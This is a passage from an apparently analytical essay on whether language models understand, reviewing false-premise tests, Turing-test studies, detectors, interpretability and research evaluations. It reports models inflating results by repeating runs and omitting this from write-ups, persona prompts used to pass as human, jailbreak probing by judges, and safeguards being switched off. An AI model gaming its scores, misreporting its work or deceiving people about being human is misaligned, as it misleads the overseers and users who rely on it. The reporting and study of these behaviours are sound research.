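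*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tried a longer version of this prompt on 51 new questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones. Most of its mistakes on sensible questions involved things nobody could be expected to know, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

Those totals leave out a harder test, in which GPT-3 rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the prompt's examples of nonsense. One of those examples was "Where do rocks learn to play piano?", and GPT-3 also rejected the sensible question of where *people* learn to play piano. It had also rejected a question about how a hard drive works, until the experimenter noticed that every example beginning with "How" was nonsense and added two sensible ones. GPT-3 was evidently relying partly on the words in the examples, not only on whether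 a question made sense.

In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter made the nonsense question famous in *The Economist*. For example, he and David Bender had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

The user "rictic" replied on LessWrong, a discussion forum, with a two-sentence version of the "yo be real" prompt. With this version, GPT-3 could often distinguish sensible questions from nonsense. Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that it was actually distinguishing common questions from unusual ones. To test this, he allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that the model couldn't answer, and gave one example of each kind.

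Some of the results supported Davis. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is an odd but meaningful question. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. But it also answered "I don't know" when asked the name of the prophet Amos's mother and "yo be real" when asked the name of Amos's pet lobster, which is the right distinction. Davis, who had asked only about 25 questions, concluded that GPT-3 was probably doing better than chance but was not reliable.

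Another problem with treating the prompt as a reply to Hofstadter is that it includes a warning that some questions may be nonsense. Suppose that only one question in 1,000 is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a given question is nonsense, a reader needs evidence that is about 4,000 times as likely if it is nonsense as if it isn't. If half of the questions are nonsense, evidence that is only four times as likely is enough, and the rarity of "bridge" and "Egypt" in the same question might provide it. So the results with the prompt show that GPT-3 had some information about which questions made sense, but Hofstadter could still say that anyone who understood bridges would not have needed the warning.

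A user who does not realise that her question is confused will not add a warning either, so the model's behaviour without one is what matters for her. By December 2022, users were reporting that the newly released ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt.

### False premises in 2026

Nonsense also comes in degrees. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) separates pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", from sentences that are odd but would make sense in the right story. One of Hofstadter's questions, about the record for walking across the English Channel, sounds like nonsense, but a man once walked through the Channel Tunnel in about 11 hours.

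Questions with a false premise matter more in practice, because people ask them sincerely. Someone might ask why antibiotics cure flu faster in children than in adults, without knowing that antibiotics don't cure flu. A good answer would correct the mistake rather than reinforce it with a fluent explanation of the supposed difference.

Some models still do badly on such questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions that contained a false premise, such as questions about the properties of things that don't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them, compared with about 26% for Gemma, a small model from Google, and about 13% for a Llama model from Meta. The on-device model was able to decline questions, and did so for about three in ten of those with a false premise and only one of 150 that had proper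 answers.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions that people had asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, 500 with a false premise and 500 without. If models were less confident when a premise was false, a program could use their confidence to warn the user. A perfect warning system would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The scores for five models ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, even when the researchers trained a detector on several measures of confidence. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the better models, gave an average rating of 0.93 to sound questions and 0.84 to those with a false premise.

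Earlier tests had made this look much easier. On an older set of questions, detectors could separate answerable from unanswerable ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99. But the two groups also differed in topic and vocabulary, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* attributes most of the success to those differences. Davis had raised the same objection four years earlier, with weaker statistics.

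According to *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), models tend to adopt an unsupported premise when they can use it to complete the task, but not when it has no bearing on the answer. For example, a model would be more likely to accept a made-up price per mile in a question about the cost of a journey than in one about its length. Models tend to stop and check when a number they need is missing, but not when a wrong number fills the gap.

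These scores are a poor guide to the best chatbots of late 2026, because the on-device study compared small models and Qwen2.5-7B is small and two years old. People also accept false premises. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. A model's score on such questions is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same questions. Still, the tests show that models released after GPT-3 also give fluent answers to confused questions, and that users may get no warning from a model's own confidence.

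### Five minutes with a stranger

The simplest experiments on whether people can spot a language model give the judge one conversation partner at a time. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game called "Human or Not?", in which more than 1.5 million people held anonymous two-minute chats and then guessed whether their partner was human. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* found that, after five-minute conversations, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. In a second group, GPT-4o reached 77%, slightly above the 71% for real people.

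In the three-party test, the judge can compare the model with an actual person who is also trying to convince her that they are human, whereas a judge who sees only one partner has to rely on her idea of a person. Judges in the three-party test identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2026) report the main experiments with newer models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They released the first results in 2025 and published the full study in May 2026 in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom the judge had to identify.

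The judge saw two chats on a split screen and wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that speed would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which of the two was human, rated her confidence and gave her reasons. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. A typical conversation had only eight messages, so the judge had about four chances to ask something.

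The language models received one of two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also supplied recent news and other facts that the human players would know. The persona version added instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This persona had been the most successful in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models.

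With the persona, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73%, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B had 56%. With only the basic instructions, their win rates were 36% and 38%. ELIZA, which the experimenters included to check that judges were paying attention, had a win rate of 23%, and GPT-4o with the basic instructions had 21%.

The two groups of judges differed, and a later experiment gave a third group more time:

| Machine's win rate | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
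|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Students may have done better because they were questioning fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. They still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time when it played the persona.

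The longer experiment partly addresses the complaint that five minutes is too short. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. All 396 games lasted the full 15 minutes, and the typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. Judges still could not reliably pick out the human. LLaMa-3.1's win rate among Prolific judges was nine points lower than in the short games, but with about 150 games in each experiment, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. GPT-5's rate cannot be compared directly with GPT-4.5's, because both the model and the game length changed.

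### What gave the machines away

Judges made small talk about the other party's day or job in 61% of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had in mind, in only 12% of games.

Judges who asked about the weather or human experiences did worst. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training data contain so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The judges who did best typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to make a model abandon its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Lacker's 2020 advice still looks sensible, but few judges tried either kind of message, so it isn't clear whether the messages exposed the machines or the people who thought of them were better judges anyway.

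Knowing about language models didn't consistently help people detect one, and neither did using chatbots often. Frequent use may not have helped because people who use a chatbot every day mostly see its normal manner, which the persona prompt was meant to remove.

Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they said they had judged someone human for not knowing something "that any AI should know". A model in this test therefore has to hide knowledge, the reverse of the problem Turing's machine was supposed to face. Bergen told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the successful models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would. But if the models had imitated ignorance perfectly, it would not have helped judges identify the humans. Feigning ignorance seems to have helped the models without fully closing the gap with humans.

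Some judges also wrongly expected machines to be polite and helpful, and took ELIZA for a human because it was neither. ELIZA passed as human in nearly a quarter of its games, and several of the people who chose it explained that it was sarcastic or that an AI would not be so rude. They were not crediting it with intelligence, so this was not simply the ELIZA effect.

Judges' expectations also explain how a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. A win rate of 73% means that GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of a person better than most of the actual people did. It also means that GPT-4.5 could be distinguished from a person, because a judge who always reversed her verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The judges noticed a difference between the two chats but usually drew the wrong conclusion from it.

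Jones and Bergen argue that stylistic tricks alone can't produce such a result, since the machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This seems too strong, because the persona instructions more than doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without adding to the model's knowledge of the world or improving its reasoning. If judges care mostly about manner, changing a model's manner can be enough to win. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

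The result still matters even though it depends on instructions. Anyone who wants to deceive people can write a persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen point out that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. But this dependence makes the result poor evidence for or against understanding, because GPT-4.5's level of understanding was the same whether it won or lost.

### Judging conversations from the outside

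A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), addressed a similar question with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. The tests covered three language tasks (conversation, word association and describing pictures) and three visual ones. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, in most of these tests a judge looked at one finished response and decided whether a person or a machine had produced it, and the judges of conversations could not ask any questions.

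Zhang and colleagues score each task by averaging the percentage of human responses that judges recognised as human and the percentage of machine responses they recognised as machine-made. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In conversation, judges recognised people 66% of the time and machines 47%, for a score of 0.57. They recognised real conversations between two people as human only 64% of the time.

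Zhang and colleagues also held a live test in which a judge questioned a person and a machine. Here, by contrast, judges at first identified GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, even when the human player was trying to act like a machine. GPT-3.5 sometimes said it was an AI when asked about politics or violence, and it was suspiciously good at technical chemistry and physics. The timing and length of its replies may also have given it away, despite efforts to disguise both.

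The researchers then repeated the live test with Llama 3 70B after switching off its safeguards. Over 188 trials with 28 judges, detection was no longer perfect, although it improved with more exchanges, up to a maximum of eight. The perfect score against GPT-3.5 may therefore have been due more to the model's built-in habits than to how well it could converse. A chatbot trained to say what it is is easy to catch, but anyone who removes that training makes detection harder.

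Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to pass as human had little correlation with standard measures of AI performance. This widely repeated finding rests on picture captions, which were scored by how closely they matched captions written by people. For example, a model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for human work. This shows that good captions and human-looking captions are different things. If the finding held for every ability, it would be strong evidence that imitation and understanding are separate abilities, but the study did not compare imitation in conversation with mathematics, reasoning or knowledge.

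For conversation, the better evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, which changed the win rate while leaving the model alone.

### Machines as judges

If people can't tell human text from machine text, there may be no difference, or they may be missing one. Software can help determine which is true.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave machine judges 557 pairs of chats from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, each pair made up of one chat with a person and one with a machine. The human judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89%. Without any training for the task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. The machine judges could only read the chats, whereas the human judges had been able to ask questions.

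The persona prompt, which tells a model to act like a shy 19-year-old, explains much of the variation. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified machines with basic instructions 96% of the time, but machines playing the persona only 59% of the time. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and the human judges from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. It uses a language model to measure how probable each word is, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. The persona seems to change a model's manner without removing this statistical difference.

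GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's sentences come from rules that a person wrote, so they lack the statistical pattern GPTZero looks for, but anyone who reads them for meaning can see that something is wrong. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models, not machines in general.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much information was available to judges. People and models answered questions about short stories that involve irony, deception or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human judges then saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to say which was which.

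A simple statistical program that looked at features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could separate GPT-4's answers from people's with 98% accuracy. For GPT-5 the figure was 93%, so the newer model's answers were more like people's but still easy for the program to tell apart. People did worse against GPT-5 than against GPT-4, but they beat chance against both. GPT-5 did far better than people as a judge, mainly by using the denser punctuation and greater repetition in the model's answers and the more frequent typing errors in people's.

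So in these short written answers, at least, the difficulty comes mostly from the readers. Zhao and colleagues call it a failure of "readout" rather than a lack of information in the text. Their human judges had one advantage over GPT-5, in that their explanations better matched what had guided their choices.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for machines, using a simple classifier trained on examples of human and machine text. In conversation it recognised people 65% of the time and machines 67% of the time, although it was given only single sentences while human judges saw whole conversations. But the classifier had been trained on the same models it was later tested on. When tested on a model that was not in its training data, it did slightly worse than people. When given only as much training as human judges had received in a separate experiment, it did about as well as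 those judges.

Several differences between the studies therefore affect the results. GPTZero and Zhang and colleagues' classifier were trained for the task on examples, while the language models in the other two studies were not. Zhao and colleagues used complete written answers without a persona, which gave a reader more punctuation and repetition to notice than a few lines of slang would. Results also depend on how old the judging model is. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better than chance on Jones and Bergen's chats, and when Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the human answer, it usually picked its own because it mistook longer answers for human ones. Newer models are much better judges, but Hager and colleagues warn that these models came out after the ones they judged and may have been trained on their output.

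The 89% would also be lower in ordinary life, where nobody supplies a real person for comparison. Given one chat at a time, GPTZero was right 77% of the time. Suppose that one in twenty strangers on a website is a bot, and that the detector is equally accurate for bots and people. Of 1,000 strangers, it would flag about 39 of the 50 bots and 219 of the 950 people, so only about 15% of those it flagged would be bots. A website could use such a detector to decide which accounts to look at more closely, but it would be unfair to ban anyone on this evidence alone.

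### Better judges and longer conversations

"Nearly impossible to catch out" is a fair description of a strong model told to play a person, when ordinary people have 15 minutes or less and can use only text. OpenAI has released stronger models than GPT-5, so the description is unlikely to have become less accurate. It doesn't fit a chatbot with its normal settings, which will usually say it is an AI if asked. And software can still find differences in the text that people miss.

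It is not yet clear whether skilled people could do better. Zhang and colleagues gave their language tests to 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine-made responses but no better at recognising human ones. However, these experts were reading finished text, and an expert's main advantage may be in the questions she asks. Judges who were trained by being told after each answer whether they were right improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been chance.

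The effect of time is also unclear. Extra exchanges helped a little in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate, and Hager and colleagues found no simple relation between length and accuracy either. But most of those judges were making small talk, and an extra hour might help more if they spent it on planned questions. For example, a judge could return to a story from the start of the conversation, teach the other party an invented game and play it, or ask for an opinion and then argue against it.

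Jones and Bergen suggest testing for an hour or more, recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules of their bet already require a test this long, since each of three judges gets two hours with every candidate.

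With only three judges, though, luck would play a large part. An experiment would need about 150 independent games to have an 80% chance of detecting that expert judges are right 60% of the time rather than 50%. At two hours each, the games would take 300 hours, which a university could afford and an AI company could afford easily. To find out whether a few judges are exceptional, the experimenters would have to test the best performers again, because if 100 people guessed their way through ten games each, at least one would probably get nine or more right by luck.

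Such an experiment would settle whether anyone can still identify the machine by talking to it, but not whether the machine understands what it says. To test understanding, the judge should know from the start that she is questioning a machine. She could hide a few false premises among many ordinary questions, without warning the model to expect them, and put the same questions to people who know the subject. If the best models accepted no more of the false premises than those people did, Hofstadter's way of catching them out would no longer work. If they accepted many more, it would still work for anyone who knew the subject well enough to spot the mistake.

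## What errors and internal workings show about understanding

We can test whether a model understands what it says by giving it false premises, or by asking it to define a concept and then use it. People who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Examiners can ask only a few of the possible questions about a subject, so they rely on links like this between abilities. If these links don't hold for language models, a model could do well in an exam and still fail at ordinary tasks in the same subject.

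### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to say whether an example fitted the concept, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

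GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that gives each relevant text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't, and they call the correct interpretation f*. People tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that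 any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on S but not everywhere. Exams designed for people may therefore be poor tests of models if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

The potemkin rate is the share of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. In the classification task, a model that guesses will get half of the answers right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate:

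potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The classification error rate is doubled, so a rate of 1 means that the model did no better than guessing. The average was 0.55, so the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The rates for writing and editing, which were not doubled, were both 0.40. A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures and so reports only about 20% for writing and editing, but Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the classification figures.

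To check whether the models had a wrong but consistent idea of each concept, the researchers had them produce an example or a non-example, then asked them in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, which suggests that its ideas of the concepts were incoherent rather than consistently wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time.

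But reasoning models didn't do better on everything. In another automated test, models wrote and answered new questions, then graded their own answers, some of which they had made slightly wrong on purpose. The test counted 33% of o3-mini's grades as wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. A model would also lose marks if it accidentally wrote a right answer when trying to write a wrong one, so the test may partly measure skill at making deliberate mistakes.

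### How much the failures prove

The LessWrong post's best objection is that nobody compared the models with people, so we don't know how often people would fail these tasks. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues partly address the memorising point by also requiring several correct classifications before they credit a model with passing the keystone. Models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on further questions.

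Some of the tasks also seem unfair to models. Haikus, sonnets, slant rhymes and anapests depend on how words sound, and these models receive text as tokens, without the sound. GPT-4o's "soft" may therefore resemble DeepSeek-V3's miscounted Ds more than a failure to grasp what a rhyme scheme is. Other tasks were hard, such as constructing a game in which one player's best strategy is to choose an action with a specified probability. Many economics students would want pencil and paper for that. But lack of working space can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 writes out intermediate work and did about as badly as the others.

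The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and there seems to be no published retest on the leading models of 2026. For the models tested, the study is good evidence that their functional understanding was patchier than the definitions they gave suggested. It has little bearing on human-like understanding, because a model could answer every question correctly without ever having heard a poem or regretted a purchase.

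### Looking inside a model

A wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong inside the model, but researchers can sometimes find out. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, which read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. The list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Certain directions in this space, called features, seem to correspond to concepts.

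Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* how researchers check what a feature represents. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature activated most strongly only for this bridge, which suggests that it didn't represent bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore also affected what the model wrote.

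A medical example shows how features work together. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. This is a good answer because the woman may have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight.

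The model could have reached this answer by learning that "visual disturbances" often appears near the other words in the prompt, or by inferring preeclampsia and then recalling another of its symptoms. To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with units called features, which are easier to interpret and only a few of which are active at a time. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to activating later ones. The symptoms in the prompt activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. That symptom fits a bile duct disorder, the alternative diagnosis whose features were also active.

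This is strong evidence because the last step shows that the model's answer depended on the diagnosis. But it comes from one prompt and a fairly small model, and the reconstruction leaves part of the computation unexplained.

### From concepts to principles

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding something largely means grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. A model with conceptual understanding connects many descriptions of one thing, as the bridge feature does. A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes. A model with principled understanding has a compact procedure that covers many facts, so it doesn't have to memorise each one.

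Feucht and colleagues (2026) found such a procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When asked which month is eight months after June, the model turns June into 6 and adds 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums and questions about weekdays. These neurons represent a number by its position on several circles. On a circle with five positions, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. A circle with 20 positions separates these four numbers, and larger circles rule out others such as 34. Later layers subtract 12 from 14 to get 2, which is February.

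Researchers had expected the model to count months on a circle of 12, but it uses the same procedure for sums, months and weekdays. This reuse is hard to explain if the model only reproduces memorised phrases. It is also a reason to expect correct answers to questions nobody has tested, as the equation was in Chen and colleagues' example of falling objects.

All three tiers concern functional understanding and the internal structure that supports it. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can accept every finding and still say that Llama doesn't know what February is like. Searle could do the calculations on the circles by hand without knowing that the numbers stood for months.

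### Many mechanisms, one answer

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that it is usually a mistake to look for the one place where a model understands something. The paper calls models "polyphonic", or many-voiced, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. It compares a model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left and adds its own, some expert and some foolish, until the last panel has to give a verdict.

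Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates that the answer is around 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95, although neither would be enough alone. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, as children learn at school. That method is sound, but the model didn't use it. A teacher who hears a pupil explain a method correctly can usually assume that the pupil uses it, but this assumption is unsafe with a model.

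A model's mistakes also don't always show that it lacks understanding. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Its predictions sometimes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced detours, so they concluded that it was far from learning the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its internal states. The model made errors because it represented its own position on the map too weakly on long or unusual trips. In other work, researchers found a mechanism that correctly identified whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but it could be outweighed by other mechanisms that responded to whether the statements sounded true.

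Queloz and Beckmann set four conditions for saying that a model understands what it is doing. The model must contain mechanisms that match the structure of the subject well enough for the task. The case at hand must activate those mechanisms, the model must apply them to it correctly, and they must control the answer. The *depth* of a model's understanding depends on how accurate and general these mechanisms are, and its *hold* depends on how reliably they determine what the model does.

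Queloz and Beckmann apply this to GPT-4o's failed rhyme. The model could explain the scheme and recognise the mistake, so there was something behind its fluent output. The rule may have been available when the model explained the scheme but had too little influence when it wrote. This is plausible, but nobody has traced this failure inside GPT-4o, and as they acknowledge, the model's answers alone cannot show whether the right mechanism was absent or present but overridden.

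A defender who blames a model's errors on interference needs evidence beyond the model's behaviour that the mechanism exists. If behaviour were the only evidence, any error could be explained this way, and the claim of understanding would be impossible to refute. Interference also doesn't excuse the errors, since a patient who gets the wrong diagnosis is no better off if the right one was somewhere in the network.

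Asking a model the same question several times can sometimes help distinguish poor hold from poor depth. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. The first has poor hold, so its sound procedure fails at random on 30% of attempts. The second has poor depth and relies on a shortcut that always fails on the same 30% of questions. If a user asks each question nine times and takes the most common answer, the first model's accuracy should rise to at least 90%, while the second's will stay at 70%. The test is imperfect, because interference can also make a sound procedure fail on the same questions every time, but anyone can run it without access to the model's internals.

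### Instructions for languages that nobody uses

A task where familiar word patterns lead to the wrong answer can test whether a model relies on them. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, set such a task by describing invented languages to models without example sentences. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without instruction tuning, and Qwen both with and without written-out reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs for every rule.

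In the simplest test, the prompt included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. One version told the model to write an ordinary English story, and another said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed their prompts, the two versions should have produced similar text. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the first case and 57% in the second. Llama was the only model whose outputs did not reliably differ between the two cases.

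The translation tests were much harder, with about 15 rules to combine. In one invented language, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz marked the past, present and future. In the other, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copied the ending -qw would turn the past into the future. All the models came closer to the correct translations than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched them exactly.

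The models did much worse on a version that used mainly numbers and punctuation, in which the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the output has the same character sequences as the correct answer, Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65. GPT-4o, which had done well on the other translation, scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics alone cannot explain how the models behave, and say they have not shown human-equivalent understanding. Both conclusions seem right. The drop in the last test also shows that familiar forms mattered a great deal, which is part of what the critics had claimed. The study doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because a model that follows a description of one code to translate it into another has still only received and produced text.

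### Research problems in physics and mathematics

The tests with invented languages used fairly old models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 50 theoretical physics problems with unpublished answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but no physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the literature and run its own programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

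One problem concerns a string-shaped black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper had treated a similar case in five dimensions. Solving the new problem requires recognising the connection, adapting the equations, and solving them numerically, with care at the points where they break down. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

GPT-6 Astra still got 92% right without internet access, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that it had effectively memorised large parts of the literature. But the answers were not in that literature, so the model had to apply what it had memorised to new cases.

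AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move each point in space according to polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, if a certain determinant, which measures how the map stretches volumes, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomial formulas must reverse the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

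Chandra and colleagues list other problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training, so it is hard to argue that the understanding came from them.

These results make it very hard to argue that the best models have no functional understanding of mathematics or physics. They don't show that the models understand these subjects as people do, but people can rely on a computer-checked proof without settling that question. The results also cover only part of research. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" because the solver applies known techniques to a new case. Physicists must also build theories and decide which questions to ask, and the same agents had not yet made a notable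 breakthrough in theoretical physics.

### Where strong models still fail

Models perform much less impressively on some tasks that lack a ready-made question. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, asked two models to invent a method for training language models and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After adjustment for how much it slowed training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

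Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up.

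The failure to invent a good method is weak evidence against understanding, because most researchers who understand the field would also fail to make a particular discovery on demand. Epoch also did not give people the same task for comparison. Stronger evidence comes from the newer models, which also failed to match the human method even though they had probably seen it during training. Better understanding will not fix the misleading write-ups if a model can recognise that a procedure inflates its score and still use it, as the case of Mythos 5 also suggested.

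Other evidence is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to a lack of creativity and judgment. But in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, whereas two earlier models had mostly shortened the training schedule. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

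Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a test in which an agent has to work out how an unknown material conducts heat, using a few experiments and a simulator that may leave out some of the physics. When the simulator was faulty, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning settings. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's account, in which a model may have the right abilities but need room to combine them.

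So a model's success at one task doesn't reliably predict its success at another, even when people would consider the two closely related. A physicist who could solve 49 of Chandra and colleagues' problems would be an extraordinary researcher, and nobody would expect her to have trouble with office work. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted this unevenness, and it makes step 4 more plausible even for models that understand a great deal.

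### Does a lack of human-like understanding predict failure?

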